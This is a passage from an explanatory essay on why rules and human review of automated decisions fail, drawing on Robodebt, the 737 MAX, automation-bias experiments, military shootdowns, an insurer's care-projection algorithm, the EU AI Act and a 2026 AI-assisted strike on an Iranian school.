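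Self-protection explains only part of what happened. Ryman and another official honestly believed that the scheme merely extended an older practice of averaging as a last resort. The same investigation also blamed an unrealistic timetable, pressure from a senior manager and a compliance branch with a "profound ignorance" of social security law. Lies explain some of the rest, and no procedure works well if people lie to those who apply it. But working through a single example with irregular earnings would have exposed the error.

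### Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

The fault in the Boeing 737 MAX was much harder for any one person to see. Two of these airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

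Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, is allowed to delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, these employees act for the FAA while the company pays them. The FAA eventually also delegated the review of the safety assessment that covered MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control function. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees in this role, obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

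Each judgement in the certification relied on the one before. Boeing's engineers first assessed how serious it would be if MCAS activated when it should not. They assumed pilots would recognise and counteract the problem within a few seconds, so they classed the failure in normal flight as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Pilots in the two accidents had to work out what MCAS was doing while the control column shook and their instruments disagreed.

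The classification then determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, a "major" failure did not require the detailed study of component faults that a "hazardous" one would have. Relying on one sensor therefore met the formal requirements.

Rough figures show how much safety depended on the pilots. Under certification guidance, a major failure should occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one less than about once in a billion. Suppose a sensor fails slightly less than once in 100,000 hours. If every crew copes, the sensor meets the limit for a major failure. If one crew in ten does not, the aircraft crashes about once in a million hours, roughly a thousand times as often as the guidance allows. An engineer who checked only the sensor's failure rate would find it satisfactory in both cases.

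Boeing had some evidence that the assumption was wrong. According to the House committee's 2020 report, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

The design also changed during the process. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and needed a second signal, from an acceleration sensor. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the second signal and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn still thought it worked only at high speed and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a later settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff. One of the two was the only person prosecutors charged, and a jury acquitted him.

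In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. It found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents Boeing submitted. Parts of the FAA knew about MCAS, but the information had reached separate groups in fragments, which made the danger hard for any of them to recognise. The House committee noted that Boeing and the FAA still described the MAX as compliant with the regulations. It took the two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the regulatory system needed repair.

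Certification was one of several causes. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated and poor records of a fault on the previous day's flight, whose crew landed safely. But when authorities certify aircraft, they expect that sensors will sometimes fail and maintenance will sometimes be poor.

### A wrong rule and a divided assessment

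Robodebt's central rule was simple and wrong. A single clerk with the income test, a calculator and one casual worker's payslips could have found the error in minutes. More specialists would have added little, and several lawyers had already objected. The scheme lacked a person who was both willing to look at a case and able to stop the calculation.

No comparable rule in the MAX's certification was absurd. Designers have to make some assumption about how pilots respond, and it makes sense to spend less effort on less serious failures. The trouble came from combining an optimistic assumption, a single sensor and a more powerful version of MCAS, each assessed by different people. A conscientious reviewer could have correctly approved any one document. Telling that reviewer to use more judgement would have helped only if someone had also supplied the other documents and the test pilot's result.

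The two cases therefore call for different tests. An organisation can check a rule like averaging by running it on a few real people before applying it to hundreds of thousands. Someone checking a divided assessment has to start from the accident, in this case an aircraft diving because of one bad sensor, and trace it through every document. The dam needs both tests, because the county can check 212 metres against past storms, but the threshold doesn't account for a stuck gauge, a hidden crack and a blocked road on the same night.

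### The case for rules

Neither failure is a good argument for letting officials decide as they please. Amato won because the law based payments on income actually earned in the fortnight, and the department had broken that rule. If the law had only required officials to pay what seemed fair, it would have been much harder for her to show that they were wrong. Rules also protect people whom officials dislike. Under a fixed income test, two claimants with the same payslips should receive the same payment, even if one is rude to staff.

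Written procedures benefit airline passengers, few of whom would want an inspector to approve an aircraft on instinct. Shared standards also let outsiders find mistakes afterwards. Surgeons' checklists can help too. The useful question is what happens to someone who thinks the procedure is failing in a particular case.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended safeguards for automated decisions rather than an end to them. People should have a clear route to seek a review and an explanation in plain language, and the business rules and algorithms should be published so that outside experts can examine them. To prevent legal advice from being left in draft, as it had been, the commission recommended that within three months of receiving a draft, a department either have it completed or record why it decided not to. In the payoff table, this makes doing nothing less attractive,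 because an official who shelves unwelcome advice would have to leave a written explanation that a later inquiry could find.

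## Why people who review a model's output miss its errors

A right to have someone review an automated decision helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. The reviewer of the dam's AI system could fail in two ways. If a faulty sensor makes the system draft a needless evacuation order, she may let it go out. Psychologists call this a commission error, in which a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation without checking other evidence, or even when other evidence contradicts it. If the dam is cracking and the system drafts nothing, she may not look because no alert has prompted her to, which is an omission error. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking other evidence.

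### Students with an imperfect assistant

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on both kinds of error in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the results in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Over eight flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

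Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But a student who followed the aid every time would have scored 88. The averages imply that students corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve errors and made about five mistakes on events it had handled correctly. Human supervision therefore added less than one correct response per 100 events, even though the students had perfect instruments to check the aid against.

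Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 or higher. This is unusually direct evidence that people can feel a machine has taken over part of their responsibility. But the students answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining away their mistakes.

A later experiment tested whether a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs and solo performers were equally likely to make either kind of error. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event less than 10 per cent of the time, so the second person should have helped a lot.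 The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems. A co-pilot with no other task might have helped more, but real co-pilots have other work too.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the people in the 1999 experiment as flight crews, which makes the result sound closer to aviation than it was. NASA did run a parallel study with professional pilots, who also made these errors when working in pairs, but it did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

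Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no detectable effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events. One likely reason is that people can check an instruction when it appears, but have no clear cue to look for an event the machine has missed.

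The students on the simulator seem to have followed wrong instructions because they did not look at the gauges. In another of Skitka's studies, 70 students imagined an aircraft with an engine on fire. The computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine it was, and the students knew how reliable each source was. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. But these students were given all the evidence, whereas a busy operator has to look for it. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling such errors "over-reliance" because the word implies a failing that training or a new procedure could correct. They argue that people miss what a computer has missed for several reasons, and that training does not address all of them.

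### Doctors who receive faulty advice

More recent experiments have tested people with AI advice, often in medicine. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting GPT-4o. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors the researchers had inserted. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, and those given the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse. Bad advice therefore misled physicians despite their training, but the trial can't show whether the course helped because it included no untrained physicians.

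Warning people about a particular answer may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, tested 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with planted errors. Half also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light would be less useful for errors that all the models share, and Kim and colleagues found such errors to be common.

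A wrong AI rating can badly mislead radiologists about an image they are able to judge for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The first ten suggestions were all right, which encouraged trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, an error rate that a hospital would be unlikely to accept in a product it used.

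Other studies found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made their own identification before seeing an AI recommendation. The rate at which they switched to a wrong answer to match the AI was below 10 per cent in both groups. By contrast, participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less than the correct ones. That study contrasts its result with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, though more when it was correct.

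Some of this variation probably comes from how easily people can check the advice. A dermatologist can look at the mole again, but a nurse with a short written case has little else to check the advice against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with an AI system's help. Participants corrected fewer of the system's errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

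An AI can improve accuracy overall even if its wrong advice causes errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people interpreting radiographs, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects were the same at any error rate, the AI would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 26 per cent of the time (4.8/(13.4 + 4.8)). For students, who gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, the threshold would be 42 per cent. These are only rough limits, because people would probably change how they used an AI that was wrong that often.

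These experiments mostly concern commission errors, and *What is Human in Judgment?* lists not testing omission errors as a limitation. The experimenters also plant many more errors than a reviewer of a good model would meet at work.

### Reviewing a model that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the monitoring work they do worst (cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, 2026). This work is harder when errors are rare, and a reviewer can then more easily do more harm than good.

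Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer finds and fixes four of those errors, but also overturns 2 per cent of the 990 correct decisions, or about 20. There are now about 26 errors, more than double the original number, even though the reviewer left 98 per cent of the correct decisions alone.

The same reviewer would be useful with a worse model:

| Errors by the model in 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer fixes | Correct decisions the reviewer spoils | Errors after review |
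|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |

Let *e* be the share of cases the model gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer fixes, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors if

*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

If reviewers fix 40 per cent of a model's errors (*h*) and spoil 2 per cent of its correct decisions (*f*), review reduces the total number of errors only when the model is wrong in more than about 4.8 per cent of cases. Suppose the model is wrong in only 1 per cent of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who fixes four of the ten errors must then spoil fewer than four of the 990 correct decisions to reduce the total. Even a reviewer who fixed all ten could spoil no more than nine. If an organisation improves its model but keeps the same reviewers, their review can therefore start to add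 more errors than it removes.

A reviewer who ignores the model and decides every case must be more accurate than the model to reduce the number of errors. But a less accurate reviewer can still reduce it by checking only the cases where the model is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the dam's sensors disagree in 50 of the 1,000 cases, and those 50 include eight of the model's ten errors. A reviewer who checks only those 50, and still corrects 40 per cent of the errors and spoils 2 per cent of the correct decisions, fixes about three errors and adds about one, which leaves between seven and eight.

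The calculation also counts every error equally. If overturning a correct decision only delays it while a colleague looks again, 20 such delays may be worth accepting to prevent four disasters. In the example, review is worthwhile if the benefit of fixing an error is more than about five times the harm of overturning a correct decision.

Reviewers may also have good reason to defer. Suppose the decision is a yes or no, the model is right 99 per cent of the time, the reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the model is right in

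(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 92 per cent

of cases. A reviewer who knows this and has no other information should approve everything if the two kinds of error are equally bad. All ten errors then go through, and the organisation is paying for a check that cannot change anything. Telling this reviewer to be less trusting would make the results worse. She needs evidence that the model did not have, or some sign of which cases it finds difficult.

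### Shooting at friends and at an airliner

Crews who operated Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, had very little evidence of their own during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply and had about a minute to decide.

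On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). The system had also misidentified this aircraft as a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile defence system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Relying on the software made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people might be too slow. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms, and fewer than one in five of its warnings would have been real.

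Patriot officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air had weakened, according to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

But automation bias only partly explains the Tornado's loss. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed without its crew knowing. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider air picture. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from around the world, although Iraq was the only enemy. The battery's crew followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would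 probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but operators with only the same screen and no identification signal from the aircraft might have fired anyway.

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) compared the crew's memories with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing steadily to nearly 13,000 feet by the time the ship fired, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending, and several remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet.

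The crew had also identified it as an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a signal that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says it came from an aircraft on the ground. The investigators thought that one crew member became convinced of the threat and then unconsciously distorted later information to fit that belief, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Another officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgment. He decided to fire within about three minutes and 40 seconds of learning of the possible threat.

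The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. Relying more on Aegis might have saved 290 people. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, since the aircraft had left an airfield that the military also used, was heading for the ship and had not answered its warnings. Aegis had the correct altitude, but the crew had to read it from changing numbers during a battle. Crowe also recommended better displays, including one that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

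The finding that nobody was culpable calls for caution because the armed forces were investigating their own people. The finding that Aegis was right is stronger because it rests on recorded data. A rule telling crews to be more sceptical of their computers could have helped the Tornado, but it would not have helped the passengers on Flight 655. In both cases, a crew expected an attack, had minutes or less to decide, and had no quick way to test what they believed.

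### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

Reviewers with plenty of time may also approve an output they think is wrong if their employer rewards them for agreeing with it. A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth raises this possibility. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients and the families of patients who have died allege that the insurer used the program to deny care. An order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) explains that their contract claims can proceed because the insurer's documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions.

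InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* cites a report by the news site STAT that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee who allowed that patient one extra day would have missed it. If it applied to an average, an extra week for one patient would have had to be offset by shorter stays for others.

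The company denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. In court, the insurer called the claim that the tool decides coverage a "faulty premise", and the court deferred that question.

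On 9 March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the insurer to hand over records on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines employees who recommend care after a hospital stay, including medical directors. The court also cited a Senate investigation which found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The algorithm may not have caused the rise, because the insurer may have changed other policies at the same time. In September 2026, the court was still setting deadlines for expert evidence, so it had not ruled on whether the allegations were true.

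The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. A physician could sign every denial, as the company's documents promised, and still have little freedom to depart from the projection. A signature alone doesn't show whether someone was free to refuse, which is why the records on pay and performance matter.

An employer may even think that such a target improves accuracy. In the example with 1,000 cases, the reviewer overturned about 24 of the model's decisions and was right about only four of them. A manager seeing those figures could reasonably tell reviewers to stop overturning the model's decisions. But that would let through the four errors the reviewer caught, and a patient who wrongly loses three weeks of care is worse off than an insurer that pays for three unnecessary weeks.

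### Who takes the blame for a failed review

If the allegations about nH Predict were true, the physicians who signed the denials would resemble what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system and the organisations behind it. The dam's reviewer is in a similar position, because the county can say she had the power to cancel the order.

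The two military cases only partly fit the crumple zone idea. In the Vincennes case, the first leaks from the inquiry did blame the crew, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, but the machine's data had been correct, and the Pentagon then cleared the captain and crew. The Patriot crew relied on a wrong classification, but the British inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules, and it listed faults in the criteria, training and equipment. Whether an operator becomes a crumple zone depends partly on how far investigators look beyond the operator's own actions.

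The legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms can create this problem. He argued that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect, so the policies give false reassurance and make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* summarizes his criticism as saying that such oversight is a rubber stamp in practice. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

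His argument is strongest where nobody has measured what reviewers catch. It is weaker as a case against human review in general, because the dermatologists in Küper's experiment did distinguish good advice from bad. Besides catching errors, a reviewer can also hear a person's objections or explain a decision.

The European Union's AI Act contains a duty of the kind Green criticises. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The article also says they should remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,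 training and authority.

This is more demanding than requiring a person's name on each decision. If the act applied to the dam, ten minutes and no training would be hard to defend. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Skitka's experiments also only partly support the duty to make people aware of automation bias, since such training reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged.

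For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because two people who examine the photographs without knowing each other's answer are more likely to make different mistakes. Skitka's pairs worked side by side on the same screen and did no better than individuals.

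None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

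Even then, the act will not settle who is responsible for a mistake that the reviewer misses. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that, for diagnostic AI, the act requires monitoring and traceable records but does not specify how to divide responsibility when a doctor and a system reach a decision together.

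## The 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders all took part in the targeting process, which also relied on old databases and new AI software.

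Counts of the dead differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The UN mission and Amnesty nearly agree, which makes the higher figure less likely. But a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people died, without treating that as a final count.

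The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Much of what the public knows about the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously, especially to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Commercial satellite images support these officials' account of the site, but no comparable evidence is available to check their account of what people at headquarters knew and expected.

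### An out-of-date record

American intelligence had classified the site as an IRGC facility years earlier. In 2013, the school and the base shared a compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese news agency's account of CNN's reporting, describes an image from December 2025 in which people seemed to be playing in the yard. Military Times reports that the school also had a website.

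The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees MIDB, the main target database, so its analysts had the first chance to prevent the strike. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

At least one analyst noticed that the site had changed and, in 2019, recorded the changes in a digital tool that was not connected to the main database. The note never reached the commanders who approved the strike. It is unclear how explicit the note was, because the Los Angeles Times describes remarks about modifications, while the headline in The Decoder describes a note identifying a school. The analyst could have pressed for a correction, but may have assumed that recording the change was enough.

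Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The age of the imagery doesn't fully explain this. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall and playground markings were already there by then, so a reviewer who looked closely might have found the mistake.

### Warnings and optional checks

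The databases also carried warnings that records on Iranian targets were out of date. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but the use of a building can also change.

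If CNN's sources are right, these commanders could have stopped the strike by holding back every target with an overdue record. They knew that such targets existed. No published evidence shows that they knew one was a school, and they could not have identified it from a warning attached to many records.

Target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, was another chance to catch the error. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone there asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official quoted in The Decoder found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that nobody outside the inquiry knows whether anyone requested a comparison of old and new satellite images.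 Without that comparison, reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it.

The Pentagon also had teams to limit civilian harm, partly by mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Its reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab, although the school had its own website and should not have been hard to find.

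### What Maven contributed

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff choose targets and plan strikes. It includes Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which ranks targets by strategic importance, according to Military Times. The Minab site entered Maven with its old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

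This sequence does not establish what part the AI played in choosing the site. The software may have moved Minab up the list, or planners may already have wanted to strike it, since the IRGC's navy was one of Central Command's main targets, and may have used Maven only to organise the strike. In both cases the mistaken classification came from the database. Central Command may not have recorded what the AI did. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that, after American strikes in Iraq in 2024, Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

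Military Times also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures have little bearing on Minab, because none of the officials who have described the inquiry claims that software misidentified the school as a base from a photograph.

They made a different complaint about AI, telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently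 from what the contract specifies. Some staff may therefore have been counting on a check that nobody had agreed to provide.

Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automated check was technically possible, but it doesn't show that Palantir had a duty to supply one before the war or that such a check would have caught this error.

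Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. If the target databases already carried warnings about old records, staff should not have needed Maven to find those records. The warnings may not have appeared on the screens that some staff used, or staff may have seen so many that they stopped paying attention. The published accounts don't establish whether staff ignored the warnings or never received them, which matters for assigning blame.

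### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but Maven condensed much of that work into minutes. According to 袁, senior Pentagon officials were also pressing junior officers to supply targets quickly. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the collapse of negotiations with Iran had left only days to assess and approve the list.

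The pace made mistakes more likely, but it probably did not make a basic check impossible. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare an old image of a site with a new one, 14 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift. Checking only the records that carried warnings would have taken less time. Real vetting involves more than one pair of images, and trained people were scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's original AI targeting programme, told reporters that the targeting profession had declined over two decades, but he still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

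Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab. Whoever made that decision could have stopped the strike by taking one site off a list of more than 1,000. The public does not know who that person was, how long they spent on the target or whether anyone told them its record was overdue for an update.

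### People, data or software

The competing explanations could both be right, because they partly address different questions. In March, former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because people had maintained the stale data. Gizmodo reports that officials also told The New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause. These officials were discussing where the wrong classification came from, while those who cited overreliance on AI in September were discussing why nobody caught it.

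The later account deserves more weight on the second point because its sources were directly involved in the inquiry and spoke after investigators had interviewed service members. But the sources were anonymous, and nobody outside the government can check their summary against the interviews. Palantir has a commercial interest in its version, but that version is consistent with everything known about the source of the error.

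Without Maven, staff working by hand from the same database could have put the same site on their list, with the same warnings and optional checks. But they would have had to work more slowly or propose fewer targets, so a low-priority building with an old record might have been left off the first day's list, or someone might have had an hour to look at it. The AI may therefore have contributed to the deaths by speeding up the work, even if it processed every record as its designers intended.

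### Which mechanisms fit the evidence

The failure best fits a common cause, in which every reviewer relied on the same mistaken record. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high as the target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders. A lawyer who asks whether an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target can correctly answer yes and still help approve an attack on a school if the record misidentifies the site. More reviewers would have added little protection unless one had looked for evidence outside the record.

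There is also good evidence that a warning was lost. The 2019 note stayed in a place where the people choosing targets did not look, unlike the warnings about Challenger's O-rings, which were weakened by repeated summaries. However, CNN's sources say that the database warnings reached commanders who had the authority to act on them.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker. Staff who assumed a record was current because Maven gave no warning would have made an omission error, like the students who missed events that their computer aid had not announced. But Bloomberg's sources attributed the habit to "some" personnel, and it is unclear whether those people worked on the Minab strike. They also had days to decide, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute.

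The strike is a poor example of people complying with a procedure instead of using their judgement. Both target databases indicated that staff had to update the Iranian records before using them, so commanders did not follow the procedure. Following it might well have saved the school. The procedure was also too permissive, because it allowed a target to go forward without vetting or a review of civilian harm.

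No published evidence shows that anyone at any stage of the process worked less carefully because others would also check the target. The approvals can't settle the question, because reviewers who trusted the record would have given the same approvals as reviewers who relied on one another. The inquiry's interviews might distinguish the two, especially if investigators asked who had opened a recent image and who had assumed someone else would.

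There is also no evidence that commanders used Maven to avoid blame, and they had an obvious reason to want speed. Attempts to direct attention elsewhere came after the strike. President Trump suggested that Iran was responsible, although analysts identified the missile fragments as parts of an American Tomahawk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hegseth's office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the inquiry. The DIA deferred to the Pentagon, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Officials often refuse to comment during an investigation, so these last two replies are weak evidence that anyone was avoiding blame.

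### Who has answered for the strike

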